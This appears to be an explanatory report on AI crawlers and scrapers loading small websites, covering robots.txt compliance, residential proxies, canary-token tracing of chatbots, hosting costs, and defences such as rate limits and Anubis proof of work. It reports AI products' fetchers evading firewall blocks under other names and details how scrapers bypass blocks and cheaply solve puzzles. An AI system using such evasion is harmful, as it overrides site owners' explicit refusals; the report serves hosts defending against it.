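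Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken its assistant, which acts on behalf of users, for a crawler. It also said that the millions of requests Cloudflare blamed on it came from BrowserBase, a company that rents automated browsers to many customers, and that Perplexity accounted for fewer than 45,000 a day. A Perplexity spokesman called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch.

Cloudflare sells protection against bots, and its estimate of the volume is open to doubt. It had to distinguish one company's requests from those of many other programs posing as Chrome, and could easily have misattributed requests sent through a shared service such as BrowserBase.

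The argument about users is less convincing, because the customers had also blocked Perplexity-User by name at the firewall. Robots.txt arguably doesn't cover a page opened for a user, but the firewall block directly refused the user-triggered fetcher. A program that returns under another name is evading that block, even at 45,000 times a day.

### Requests through home connections

A scraper that poses as Chrome is fairly easy to spot if it sends thousands of requests from one data centre. A residential proxy company removes that clue by passing the scraper's requests to phones, televisions or computers in people's homes, which fetch the pages and send them back through the company. The map forum's log shows a household's internet address and a common browser, and the next request may come from a household in another country.

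Some owners of these devices agreed to share their connection for a little money or a free app. Others accepted terms they never read, and criminals infected some of the devices. The traffic goes through the household's connection, so if the forum blocks that IP address, the household can no longer read the forum.

A host can often tell that anonymous traffic is automated by looking at many visits together. Ten thousand visitors who each open one old thread and load none of its images are unlikely to be people, especially if they go through the threads in numerical order. A single visit is much harder to judge. Limiting requests per address has little effect when each address makes only one.

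None of this identifies the customer. The pages might be going to an AI developer, a firm that sells datasets, a new search engine or a student with a research project. The proxy company knows who pays it, but that customer may be collecting for someone else.

Hosts still often blame AI companies. Dohe (2025), in *Attack of the Bots! AI Harvesters and Libraries*, attributes the swarms that reach libraries to the operators of AI bots. This is plausible, since complaints have grown along with the demand for training data, and iTnews has reported that some AI companies use proxies. But the timing can at most implicate the industry, not a particular company. Weinberg also found that few institutions had tracked bots before a crisis, which left many without earlier traffic data for comparison.

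An accurate user agent may identify only the software a crawler uses. According to *AI web scrapers* (2025), a website owner checked the site's suspicious traffic in June 2025 and found that about half of it had a user agent naming Scrapy, a free program that anyone can use to collect web pages. The owner could block requests that named Scrapy but still wouldn't know who was sending them.

### Tracing pages through chatbots' answers

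Researchers can identify some of the companies that receive pages from anonymous scrapers by showing each visitor a slightly different page and checking which version a chatbot repeats. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks, which the server filled with different words for each new visitor. One scraper might receive a page saying that Alice comes from New York and likes ice cream, while another receives one saying that she comes from Los Angeles and likes pie. If a chatbot later says that Alice is from Los Angeles, it probably got the page through the second scraper.

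The researchers counted each combination of user agent and network as a separate visitor. The sites averaged 592 visitors each, even though they were new and described nothing real. After two months the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites, and 18 repeated some of the planted words.

A chatbot might also invent a word that happens to match, so the researchers ignored any scraper linked to a chatbot by only one word on one site. The smallest set had 4,761 possible words. If a chatbot picked two words at random from sets of that size, the chance that both matched the version shown to any one of 592 visitors would be about 1 in 38,000. Chatbots favour common names, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but coincidence can't explain a pattern that recurs across several sites.

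Many of the links were expected. ChatGPT, for example, repeated words that the server had shown to OpenAI's declared search crawler. But six of the 18 chatbots repeated words shown only to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, got pages through visitors posing as Chrome and Safari. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was linked to so many browser names that the researchers suspect it rotates through a list, possibly to avoid detection.

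Half of the 18 chatbots repeated words shown only to another company's search crawler. Claude repeated words shown to the crawler for Brave, a search engine it is publicly known to use. Perplexity, Grok and Alibaba's Qwen repeated words shown to Googlebot, a connection nobody had documented. Those requests came from Google's own network, so the chatbots apparently got the text from Google's search results rather than from a scraper posing as Googlebot. A host who blocks all of Anthropic's bots but admits Brave's may therefore still find the forum's threads in Claude's answers, and would have to leave Brave's search results to prevent this.

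In 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser. In the spring 2026 tests, Perplexity's answers contained words shown to PerplexityBot and Googlebot, but none shown to a disguised browser. That doesn't disprove the accusation. The researchers used only 20 sites and queried Perplexity from one university's network. They also didn't use a firewall to block crawlers, so Perplexity had less reason to disguise its own.

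Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and put a full ban in the robots.txt files of the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating material from both groups, while DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both. The chatbots or the search engines behind them had saved the pages before the ban, so most of this repetition probably wasn't disobedience. The researchers didn't test sites that had banned crawlers from the start, where a ban should have more effect.

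Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt* used a simpler version of the method that needs only one page. It put a unique string on the page and asked 12 assistants to read it. An assistant that repeats the string must have received the page, even if the log shows no bot with its name. Many of the 12 requested the page through proxies, hired scrapers or programs with generic names.

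A forum could try this method too, preferably on a decoy page, since few members would want their posts altered. It would identify only companies whose assistants look up pages to answer questions. Seiden and colleagues think the method could be extended to training data, but a model trained on the page may not be released for months and may never repeat the planted words. For now, a scraper that collects pages through home connections and sells them for training can stay anonymous.

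### The sellers of proxies and scraped data

The companies that sell this access are less secretive than their customers. Bright Data, formerly Luminati, collects pages through apps on smart TVs and previously sold the connections of people who used Hola, a free service for hiding one's location online. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, sells residential proxies and also scrapes sites itself. TollBit's 2025 report lists Firecrawl, Apify and Zyte among the scraping services for hire. An AI developer that buys from such a firm may never contact the forum's server, so responsibility for the visit is easy to dispute.

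Action against proxy networks has mostly targeted crime. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, a network of more than 19 million internet addresses, many of them belonging to people who had installed free VPN programs without knowing what else the programs did. Police arrested the man accused of running it. In January 2026 Google took legal action to shut down the web domains of IPIDEA, which it described as one of the world's largest residential proxy networks. Google estimated that it had made millions of devices unavailable as proxies. Its main concern was hacking and espionage, but scrapers can rent connections from the same networks, so community hosts may also benefit, at least until the scrapers find another seller.

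In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued four companies over scraping: Perplexity, Oxylabs, the proxy seller AWMProxy, and SerpApi, which sells data from search results. Reddit alleged that it had blocked them and that they were taking its members' posts from Google instead. It said it had set a trap by publishing a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity produced the contents within hours. Seiden and colleagues later found the same connection between Googlebot and Perplexity on sites unrelated to Reddit, though their experiment can't show whether a company such as SerpApi was in between. A small forum could set the same trap at almost no cost, but hardly any could pay for a lawsuit.

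PPC Land describes a technical remedy proposed by Cloudflare. A company that fetches pages for someone else would name its customer in the request and say how the customer intends to use the page. Bots that abused the system would lose their trusted status on every site that uses Cloudflare. This might work for a service like BrowserBase, whose customers may be happy to be identified. Sellers of residential proxies have little reason to join, since their customers pay to look like someone else.

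### What "AI companies ignore robots.txt" gets right and wrong

GPTBot and ClaudeBot, two of the most important training crawlers, obeyed robots.txt in both controlled tests, so the complaint that it never works is wrong about them. Cloudflare figures reported in January 2026 by No Hacks, a reference site on AI user agents, imply that each of the two reached more than 90 times as many different pages as PerplexityBot. A host who wants to keep a forum's future posts out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own training crawls can do so with a few lines in robots.txt.

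The complaint is accurate for Bytespider, and increasingly for user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity openly state that these fetchers ignore robots.txt as a matter of policy. A member who objects to an assistant answering from the Chile thread may find this no better than disobedience, but it calls for a different response. Hosts can challenge a published policy, and standards bodies or lawmakers could decide that such fetchers must comply.

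Nobody can yet say how much anonymous traffic AI companies send or pay for. There is some basis for suspecting them, because the experiments with planted words show that several chatbots receive pages through disguised visitors. It is still unclear from those experiments what share of a forum's unexplained visits end up in an AI product.

Hosts are also likely to overestimate how many crawlers disobey if they judge by their own logs. Once a site bans crawlers, the obedient ones fetch robots.txt and leave, so nearly all the remaining automated page requests come from programs that ignore the ban, whether most crawlers obey or very few do. This helps explain why Weinberg's respondents found robots.txt ineffective against overload, even though some of the largest AI crawlers follow it.

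## What heavy crawling costs a small host

The number of requests a server receives is a poor guide to how much work they cause. Weird Gloop found that on its game wikis, a cached page usually takes less than 20 milliseconds of processing time, while a comparison between two old versions of an article often takes one to two seconds because the server has to generate it afresh. Scrapers follow every link, so many of their requests are for slow pages like these comparisons.

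### How a few requests can fill a server

Suppose the map forum's server has four processor cores, each of which works on one page at a time. The server could answer 200 requests a second if every page came from the cache in 20 milliseconds, but only four if every page took a second to build. A crawler that requested five of these slower pages a second would keep all four cores busy, and the queue would grow until the crawler stopped. An old forum thread is probably quicker to build than a wiki comparison, but a small server can still handle only a few requests at a time for pages that aren't in its cache.

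Crawlers can use up database connections as well as processor time. Forum software needs a connection to build a page, and the database accepts a limited number at once. When crawlers hold all of them, anyone else who needs a page built has to wait, even a member who only wants to read a short new thread. The cache often can't help signed-in members, because their pages show their name and unread messages, so the server usually has to build each page separately. Guests reading a popular thread may get cached pages and notice nothing, while the members who write the posts can't load the forum.

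Searches are also hard to cache because there are so many possible queries. Weinberg quotes Jason Casden of the University of North Carolina's libraries, who counted about 15 searches containing "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024. On 4 December alone there were 11,329, from thousands of addresses. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025) describes a similar problem at SourceHut, which hosts software projects. Crawlers request pages such as "git blame", which shows who last changed each line of a file and takes a lot of computation to produce.

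Crawler traffic matters little while the server has capacity to spare. Weinberg points out that a rise from 20% to 40% of capacity for a few hours affects nobody, whereas a rise to 90% or 100% can bring the site down. One institution in the survey supplied a graph of its processor load over one hour. The load stayed below 25% until shortly before 12:20, when bots arrived and drove it to 100%. Staff restarted the server, but when it came back at about 12:37, the load immediately returned to 100%. By 12:55 the bots had gone and the load was normal again.

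A monthly average doesn't show short surges in traffic. Weird Gloop receives about 250 million bot requests a month, or roughly 100 a second, but they often come in bursts of more than 1,000 a second. Bots use about half of its processor time over the long run, and Weird Gloop blames their bursts for about 95% of the slowness and outages on wikis.

### Wikimedia's 65%

The best-known figure on the cost of crawling comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's host. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain that the foundation keeps copies of recently requested articles in data centres close to readers. If nobody nearby has opened an article for a while, the request goes to a core data centre, which costs the foundation much more. While moving some systems, staff noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the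 core centres came from software that ran JavaScript, as a normal browser would. They looked more closely and found that bots sent at least 65% of this expensive traffic, though they made only about 35% of all page views.

Bots made 35% of page views and 65% of expensive requests, and people made the rest. If both figures count the same kind of request, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach a core data centre.

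The ratio depends on how well Wikimedia can recognise bots. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the foundation saw unusually high traffic in May and June 2025 and at first attributed it to people. After improving its detection, it concluded that much of the increase came from bots built to pass as human. The 35% may therefore be too low. If bots had made half of the page views, the ratio would fall to just under two. But the 65% is a minimum, and a higher figure would raise the ratio. Crawlers still cost more per page than readers do, but the multiple is uncertain. The 65% also describes traffic, so bots didn't necessarily cause 65% of the foundation's spending.

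Crawlers can harm a site without bringing it down, by using up its spare capacity. The bandwidth Wikimedia needed for images and videos grew by 50% from January 2024 to April 2025, mostly because of programs collecting pictures from Wikimedia Commons, its library of 144 million files. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and a few of the foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues write that Wikimedia can normally handle such surges, but that bots had left it with less spare capacity. A small host faces the same problem when a popular video links to its wiki.

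A Wikipedia editor, HaeB, replied that the Wikimedia Foundation was partly to blame. It had published no bulk download of Commons files for over a decade, so people who wanted the whole collection had no considerate way to get it. Mueller agreed that a download might help researchers, but doubted that it would satisfy companies, which prefer a tool that works on every site. HaeB's criticism is fair about pictures, but it doesn't explain why bots also scraped text that Wikimedia already offered in bulk.

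Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation traced millions of automated requests to OpenAI's agents, and that this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata query service in May 2026.

### More than a billion addresses for one history

The most detailed account of crawler load is Ryabitsev's *Creepy crawlies* (2026), which describes git.kernel.org, a site that publishes the Linux source code and a record of every change, or commit, to it. The site has 90 processor cores in five locations, far more than a hobby forum has. But it has the same weakness as a small wiki, because its software can produce far more pages than anyone would want to read.

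The main Linux repository contains about 1.48 million commits. The site also holds about 922 copies of it, which developers use for their own work. The server stores the shared commits efficiently, but it gives each commit a separate address in every copy. If each copy contains the full history, there are about 1.36 billion addresses (1.48 million × 922) for essentially the same material. Visitors can also view each commit in other formats or compare any two commits, and a single copy allows more than a trillion such pairs.

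A single command, "git clone", downloads the entire history, and Ryabitsev encourages people to use it so that other copies exist if the site ever disappears. Scrapers instead request the commits from these addresses one web page at a time.

Scrapers send most of the roughly 6 million requests for commits that the site receives each day. Its proof of work, a calculation that a visitor's browser must complete before it gets the page, stops 66% of these requests. Another 33%, or about 2 million, get through. Producing pages for scrapers keeps 14 to 16 of the site's 90 cores constantly busy. Ryabitsev puts this at 20% of capacity, though 14 to 16 cores are closer to 16–18%. The site spends more processor time showing commits to scrapers than on all legitimate use, including downloads.

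Fifteen cores provide about 1.3 million seconds of processor time a day, or roughly two thirds of a second for each of 2 million pages. That is not far below Weird Gloop's timing for old comparisons. At 2 million pages a day, the scrapers would need almost two years to fetch all 1.36 billion addresses once, but they could fetch every commit in a single copy in less than a day.

Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2% of traffic is legitimate. If that means 2% of the 6 million daily requests, about 120,000 are legitimate, and scrapers still account for about 94% of the requests that get past the proof of work. The estimate involves some guesswork, since Ryabitsev can't identify every visitor and assumes that someone who wants an old commit from an abandoned copy is probably not a developer. Some of those visitors may be students or people tracing an old bug. Even if the legitimate share were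 twice as high, scrapers would send nearly all of the requests.

The site has enough capacity to absorb the load, so ordinary visitors will probably find it fast. But Ryabitsev is switching off features that generate huge numbers of URLs or require a lot of processing, and anonymous visitors will notice the difference.

### Smaller servers

EN World, a news site and forum for tabletop role-playing games, has much less spare capacity. For *EN World remains calm amidst a plague of AI bot swarms*, Codega (2026) interviewed its owner, Russ Morrissey, who had found the server down one morning at about 9 a.m. British time. He would have expected a couple of hundred registered users and a few thousand guests at that hour, but the site showed 18 humans and 90,000 bots. By early October 2026, the number of bots had reached nearly 200,000. Morrissey says the main limits are database connections and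 processing power.

Forum software generally counts a visitor as online if they have opened a page in the last few minutes, and a scraper that changes its address with every request can look like thousands of guests, so the count doesn't mean that 90,000 separate programs were reading the forum. The 18 humans are also a misleading baseline, because the server was already failing and most members probably couldn't get in. The count is good evidence of an overload but is little help in estimating the usual balance between people and bots.

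Weird Gloop has the capacity to serve tens of millions of human page views. Bots now use about as much of its computing power as everything else combined, and the company estimates that without constant blocking they would use about ten times as much as everything else. It doesn't explain how it arrived at the estimate, and nobody can know exactly how much scrapers would request if they weren't blocked. They might stop after getting what they wanted, though they would be unlikely to run out of pages on a wiki with a billion addresses.

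Museum-digital, a platform where museums publish their collections, normally handled 10 to 30 requests a second in late 2024. The platform's *updates ai scrapers and resilience* (2025) reports about 300 a second in late November 2025 and often 500 to 700 by 9 December. That is roughly a thirtyfold increase in a year. Small hosts don't usually plan their equipment for such growth, especially when it brings no new readers.

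Crawlers that identify themselves can be a burden too. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a database of charitable donors counted 214 page loads by bots for every one by a human in a week of August 2026. Amazon's AI search crawler alone was reading 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the site's 1.5 million pages every 13 days. It had never sent the site a visitor, and the owner blocked it. Unlike EN World, this owner knew who was responsible for the traffic and could block the crawler by name.

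### Two surveys of libraries, museums and archives

These hosts wrote about crawlers because they had trouble with them, so their experience can't show how common the trouble is. Surveys give somewhat better evidence. Weinberg's survey, run by the GLAM-E Lab in April 2025, covered 43 institutions. Of the 39 with rising traffic, 27 blamed bots, seven thought bots might be involved, three didn't blame them and two had no way to tell.

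In the summary, Weinberg says the 27 blamed "AI training data bots", but the question mentioned only "bot traffic", and Weinberg calls attributing traffic "more art than science". The survey's title did refer to AI, so many respondents may have been thinking of AI crawlers. The title may also have attracted institutions already worried about them, which would add to the sample's bias towards collections in trouble.

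In interviews, one institution reported a million visits in March 2025, but only 125,000 after it removed suspected bots. Others had celebrated growing audiences for months before realising that much of the growth was automated. Some found bots in their logs but noticed no effect on the site, so more institutions have bots than have been harmed by them.

In the same month, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, which run online archives of research. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports 66 replies, 44 of them from Europe, Canada and the United States. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, over 90% of respondents were affected. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* says that repositories frequently encountered aggressive bots, often every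 week, which led to slowdowns and outages. It adds that people "often assumed" these were AI bots.

The 90% figure is probably too high for repositories in general, because a repository that had just been offline had more reason to answer than one that had noticed nothing. The two surveys are also not fully independent, since a university library could have replied to both. Both indicate that the problem was widespread by spring 2025 and reached several continents. Neither covered hobby forums, fan archives or game wikis. Those sites usually have no technical staff, which would make an overload harder to deal with, but some may be too obscure to attract many scrapers.

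### Overloads with other causes

ListenBrainz, which keeps a record of the songs its users listen to, shows how easily a host could blame AI scrapers for a slowdown they didn't cause. MetaBrainz, which runs both ListenBrainz and MusicBrainz, complained in *MusicBrainz Server update, 2025-12-16* (2025) that scrapers had discovered ListenBrainz. When the service slowed down again at the end of June 2026, the cause was fans of Korean pop music, who were submitting so many records of their listening that the servers couldn't keep up. MetaBrainz told users, "First it was AI scrapers, now it's K-pop fans". In *The K-Pop Problem*, a personal newsletter, exiledfan connects this kind of overload with fans who left the older service Last.fm and took their habits with them.

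The fans had arrived at a service that was already growing too fast. MetaBrainz's *Growing pains* (2026) reports that ListenBrainz took seven years to collect its first billion records of songs played, then added another 1.5 billion in a year and a half, about seven times the earlier pace. Its five servers for statistics and playlists used to run out of memory every few months and now run out every week. Scrapers make this worse, but even without them the service would need new software.

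The bulk downloads themselves cause part of the trouble. ListenBrainz's files have become so large that producing and copying them uses up the servers' memory and disk space and causes crashes. Offering a complete copy of a database that grows this quickly takes considerable resources, and scrapers may ignore the copy anyway.

Scrapers occupy about a sixth of kernel.org's capacity all day, but they usually aren't what takes it down. Ryabitsev blames badly designed software testing systems, which automatically fetch the latest code and check that it works. Twenty machines may request a partial copy of the same code at the same moment, and each copy takes the server a lot of work to prepare. The people running these systems are probably legitimate Linux users, and they are downloading code rather than loading web pages.

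In other cases, the effect of AI crawlers is hard to separate from other problems. Museum-digital attributes its worst week in about four years to two simultaneous problems, one of which was scraping. Some of Weinberg's respondents had trouble with search engines that sent thousands of requests within minutes. One saw search crawlers and AI scrapers arrive together and couldn't tell which had brought the site down.

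Even when automated visits are clearly the cause, their connection with AI is often an inference. Weird Gloop calls its unwanted visitors AI scrapers but admits that it has no idea who they are. The description of the bots on EN World is likewise the judgement of its owner, Morrissey. Ryabitsev plausibly suggests that years of kernel history are valuable for training because they contain no AI-written text. Even so, an individual host rarely has good enough evidence to bill anyone.

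### Money, lost access and working hours

Hosts have measured the load crawlers put on their machines far better than the money it costs them. Whether crawlers raise the bill depends largely on how a host pays for its server. EN World owns its machine and keeps it in a data centre. Morrissey says the bots haven't increased its fees, but EN World can't simply add capacity when they arrive. A site that rents from a cloud company can add capacity with a few clicks and stay online, but it has to pay for the extra capacity. The same number of bots could therefore raise one forum's bill and leave another forum's users unable to reach it.

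The one clear price in Weinberg's report is a 10% fee increase by a company that hosts collections for other institutions. The increase covered the additional traffic, so even a museum that had seen few bots might have to pay more. Other institutions already paid for protection and only had to switch on more of its features. Wikimedia has published percentages for its bandwidth and expensive traffic, but these don't translate directly into dollars because much of a network's cost is fixed. The most useful comparison would be between what the foundation spent and what it would have spent without the bots.

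The total effect of outages is hard to measure. One of Weinberg's respondents estimated that bots knocked the collection offline for about three minutes every day, which would come to about 18 hours over a year, though each interruption is short enough for many readers to miss. EN World's outages lasted longer, and Morrissey also closed the site deliberately to keep the bots out. Simple measures of downtime leave out the hours when a site is online but too slow to use, as well as any members who give up on posting an answer and don't come back.

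Working time is the least well documented cost. Almost all of Weinberg's respondents said their staff were spending more of it on bots, but the report doesn't give the number of hours. Weird Gloop describes three years of increasing effort, and PatronView's owner spent a year trying different defences, but neither kept a timesheet that would allow a comparison. Some of this work appears in a museum's salary budget, but a volunteer forum has no budget line for it. If the host of the map forum spent three hours a week reading logs and changing firewall rules, that would be more than 150 hours a year, none of which would appear on the server bill.

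The hours spent dealing with scrapers would otherwise go into the site. At ListenBrainz, one person is responsible for moving the statistics to new software, and the team has to wait two days to test each change to its database downloads. When the team also has to deal with scrapers, users wait longer for their playlists.

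## How hosts block crawlers while staying open to readers

A host can see little about a visitor beyond the name its software gives, the address it uses, how many pages it requests and whether it behaves like a browser. Every way of blocking crawlers relies on some of these clues, and scrapers can fake most of them. The simplest methods need a few lines of configuration, while more complex ones put another program or company between a forum and its readers.

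### Blocking by name, address, network or country

A host can set the server to refuse every request from a user agent such as Bytespider. This takes almost no resources and, unlike robots.txt, works even if the crawler doesn't cooperate. It rarely blocks readers by mistake, but it only stops crawlers that send their real user agent names.

Git.kernel.org, the site for the Linux source code, started with such blocks. Ryabitsev recounts that the scrapers soon posed as ordinary browsers, so the staff banned individual addresses that were crawling abandoned copies of Linux. When the scrapers spread to neighbouring addresses, the staff banned whole cloud companies' networks. This affected few readers, because few people browse from a rented server, but it sometimes blocked legitimate programs such as link checkers. Then the requests began to come from millions of home and mobile connections.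 Each address sent four or five requests and then no more, so a ban could only affect whoever used the address next.

A host who keeps banning addresses ends up blocking large parts of the internet. Textkit, a forum for learners of ancient Greek and Latin, mainly blocked crawlers by name, according to its thread *AI companies cause most of traffic on forums*. But one week its server ran out of memory five to ten seconds after every restart. The administrator assumed that scrapers were responsible and banned 7,000 blocks of 65,536 addresses each, about 459 million addresses in total. That is 10.7% of the 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older and still common addressing system.

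The ban seemed to work, but the administrator expected that it had caught quite a few normal users and hoped to lift most of it soon. Nobody knows how many people it locked out. Some of the banned addresses may be idle, while others may each serve hundreds of mobile phones, and members who are locked out can't report the problem on the forum.

Blocking a country is just as crude. A ban on Brazil would lock out all the map forum's Brazilian members, and the scraper could switch to connections in another country. Texas Digital Library's *Battlebots for Repositories* (2026), notes from a session for people who run library collections, mentions geographic patterns in the traffic but warns that VPNs, which relay requests through other places, can hide a bot's location. The patterns were fairly easy to see in 2025 but have since become much harder to spot.

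### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many pages one address can request in a given time. The map forum might allow 30 a minute, enough for someone opening several threads at once but far too few for a fast crawler. The same limit applies to everyone, so the host doesn't need to know who the crawler is. Readers who share an address, such as a class in a school, may reach the limit collectively.

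Careful rate limits can work well. *'AI' Crawlers Hammering Git Repos Across the Web* describes a group of software projects whose maintainers first paid for more server capacity, then tuned their rate limits. The load fell drastically, and the site stayed open to everyone.

Limiting how many requests each address can make only works if the scraper makes many requests from each one. In an online discussion of Anubis, a program that blocks bots, one host reported more than a million requests from over 500,000 addresses, or about two each. No sensible limit per address would catch them. Counting requests from a whole block of neighbouring addresses used to help, but William Kern of PixelGate Networks told other network operators in July 2025 that bots now come from all over a provider's address space. Limiting total traffic would lock out legitimate visitors too.

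A host can also restrict the pages that use the most server resources, as kernel.org is doing. This reduces the load even when every request comes from a new address, but readers lose access to those pages too.

### How proof of work works

Anubis makes a visitor's device do a small calculation before the server delivers a page. According to Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, the extra work would be marginal for one reader but prohibitive for someone scraping millions of sites. The programmer Xe Iaso wrote Anubis after Amazon's crawler had repeatedly knocked out Iaso's code server. Slashdot reports that blocking crawler names and suspicious traffic had failed because the crawlers changed their names and used home connections.

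When a browser requests a page, Anubis sends it a challenge, which is a string of characters. A script in the browser adds a number to the end of the string and runs both through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Nobody can predict these digits without doing the calculation, so the script tries one number after another until the result starts with enough zeros. It then sends the successful number to the server and receives a cookie that lets the browser in, normally for a week.

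The program's code, quoted in Ormandy's *Anubis*, counts zeros in hexadecimal digits and requires four by default. Each digit has 16 possible values, so the chance of four zeros is 1 in 16⁴, or 1 in 65,536, and finding a suitable number takes 65,536 attempts on average. Requiring five zeros (difficulty 5) takes 16 times as many, about 1.05 million. The server checks the answer with a single calculation.

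The wait depends on the device. A commenter on Ryabitsev's article, semiquaver, measured about 100,000 attempts a second on an iPhone 17. When kernel.org first tried Anubis, another visitor's phone made 1,200 a second before slowing to 12 and running out of time. Ormandy's free cloud server could make about 2.1 million a second.

| Difficulty | Average attempts | Slow phone (1,200 a second) | iPhone 17 (100,000 a second) | Free cloud server (2.1 million a second) |
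|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.2 seconds | under 0.01 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | 55 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 15 minutes | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 3.9 hours | 2.8 minutes | 8 seconds |

The time also depends on luck, because failed attempts don't make the next one more likely to succeed. About one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of attempts, which takes over 30 seconds on the iPhone at difficulty 5.

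Hosts can vary the puzzle by visitor. Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, the release notes from Iaso's company, shows how to score visitors by suspicion. An ordinary browser gets difficulty 2 and a more suspicious one gets difficulty 4. A host can also lower the score of anyone with a login cookie. The map forum could use this to spare its regular members the puzzle, though newcomers would still get it.

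### Kernel.org's experience

Kernel.org adopted Anubis reluctantly. Ryabitsev said in the announcement that the other options were worse, including those that would tie the site to a particular vendor. The puzzle started at difficulty 4, and the scrapers gave up almost at once. After a few months they returned and were able to solve it, so the staff raised the difficulty to 5. Phones then needed several seconds to solve the puzzle and became uncomfortably warm, but the site had a few more quiet months before the scrapers solved that level too.

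By August 2026, about a third of requests for commits were getting through. Codeberg, which hosts free software projects, also found that crawlers had learned to solve Anubis, according to *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis*, a post shared by moelf.

Anubis still stops the other two thirds of the requests at kernel.org, but the calculation may not be the reason. A simple scraper that can't run JavaScript would fail at any difficulty. The months of quiet after the change to difficulty 5 are better evidence that the calculation matters, because those scrapers had already solved difficulty 4. Their operators may have decided that the new puzzle took too much computation, or their software may have given up on pages that took too long.

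### Whether proof of work can deter a well-funded scraper

Ormandy argues that solving the puzzles takes very little computing time for an AI company. Ormandy estimated the number of sites using Anubis from the 11,508 people who had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Solving one puzzle for each site at difficulty 4 would take the free cloud server about six minutes in total, and the cookies would last a week. On these figures, the puzzle is hardest on people with slow devices, who have nothing to do with the problem.

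Defenders of Anubis reply that a scraper needs far more than one cookie per site. As the commenter NobodyNada understands it, the cookie works only for the address that solved the puzzle. This makes ordinary rate limits useful again, because a scraper that stays on one address reaches the limit, and one that keeps changing addresses has to solve a new puzzle every time.

This is a good objection to Ormandy's calculation, but it doesn't add much to the computing power scrapers need. They get about 2 million pages a day from kernel.org. If each address still requests four or five pages, they need about 450,000 solutions a day. Ormandy's server could find two a second at difficulty 5, so three such servers would be enough. Kernel.org uses 14 to 16 processor cores to produce the pages, which can be more computing power than the scrapers need for the puzzles. A scraper that solved the puzzles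 in ordinary browsers at the iPhone's speed would need about 55 devices, which is few for a company that rents millions of home connections.

Another commenter in the discussion with semiquaver points out that scrapers can also work on a thousand sites at once, so a delay on any one site barely slows them down, while a reader has to sit through the whole wait. Raising the difficulty therefore hurts readers before it hurts scrapers. Iaso advised Ryabitsev not to go above 5, but semiquaver found a mailing-list site for the video software FFmpeg set to 6, where the iPhone took about three minutes.

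Iaso has since changed the puzzle. SHA-256 needs so little memory that a graphics card can test many numbers at once. Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* announces an alternative, argon2id, which needs much more memory per attempt and so removes much of the graphics card's advantage. The new system also counts zeros in binary, so each level doubles the work instead of multiplying it by 16, and hosts can adjust the wait more finely. These changes should make it harder to solve puzzles in bulk, but a scraper can still wait longer than a reader can.

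Several people in semiquaver's discussion think this argument misses the purpose of Anubis, which is to stop crude bots from overwhelming a site by accident. It has done this fairly well, since it still turns away most requests to kernel.org after more than one round of adaptation. It suits a forum that mainly suffers from careless scrapers. A determined AI company can get past it for very little money, so it can't protect members who object to training.

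### Readers who can't pass the puzzle

The Anubis puzzle is a nuisance on an old phone and can shut some readers out entirely. One visitor with an iPhone 12 waited about eight and a half minutes, then learned that the browser was refusing cookies and the calculation would have to start again. Someone who has turned off JavaScript can't start the calculation at all. Anubis has a simpler test for these readers, which only requires the browser to reload the page when told to, but the host has to switch it on.

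People who change their browser's settings for security may have the most trouble. Many of the new puzzles run on WebAssembly, a fast format for browser programs, and some people disable it. Iaso's solution in *I hate compilers* is to translate the puzzle into ordinary JavaScript so that nobody is locked out. The JavaScript version will run more slowly, because disabling WebAssembly usually also disables the part of the browser that makes JavaScript fast.

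Kernel.org's first version of Anubis challenged only programs with "Mozilla" in their user agent, as almost all modern browsers have, so people using the text browsers Lynx and w3m were not challenged. A scraper could also avoid the challenge by no longer posing as a modern browser, but it would then be easier to block by name.

Nobody seems to have measured how many readers give up during the calculation. A person who closes the page before it finishes looks much like a failed bot in the server's log, so some of the requests kernel.org counts as stopped may have come from people.

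### Commercial filters and the firms behind them

In its documentation for Anubis, Techaro calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" and recommends that most sites try something else first, suggesting that Cloudflare is probably enough. A service of this kind receives every request before it reaches the forum. The company can compare traffic across all its customers, which a small host cannot do. An address that requests only four threads from the map forum may therefore stand out because it has requested thousands of pages elsewhere.

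The Texas Digital Library tried most of the cheaper options first. Banning IP addresses exhausted the staff, and extra web server modules, automatic bans and the collection software's rate limits failed. It bought more capacity, which made some people wonder whether libraries were subsidising big technology companies. It considered Anubis, which had little support, and Cloudflare, which was expensive. Its invisible browser tests worked in June 2026, though apparently less well than before. Texas A&M University's collection, which at one point crashed every night, now uses Cloudflare through the campus IT department.

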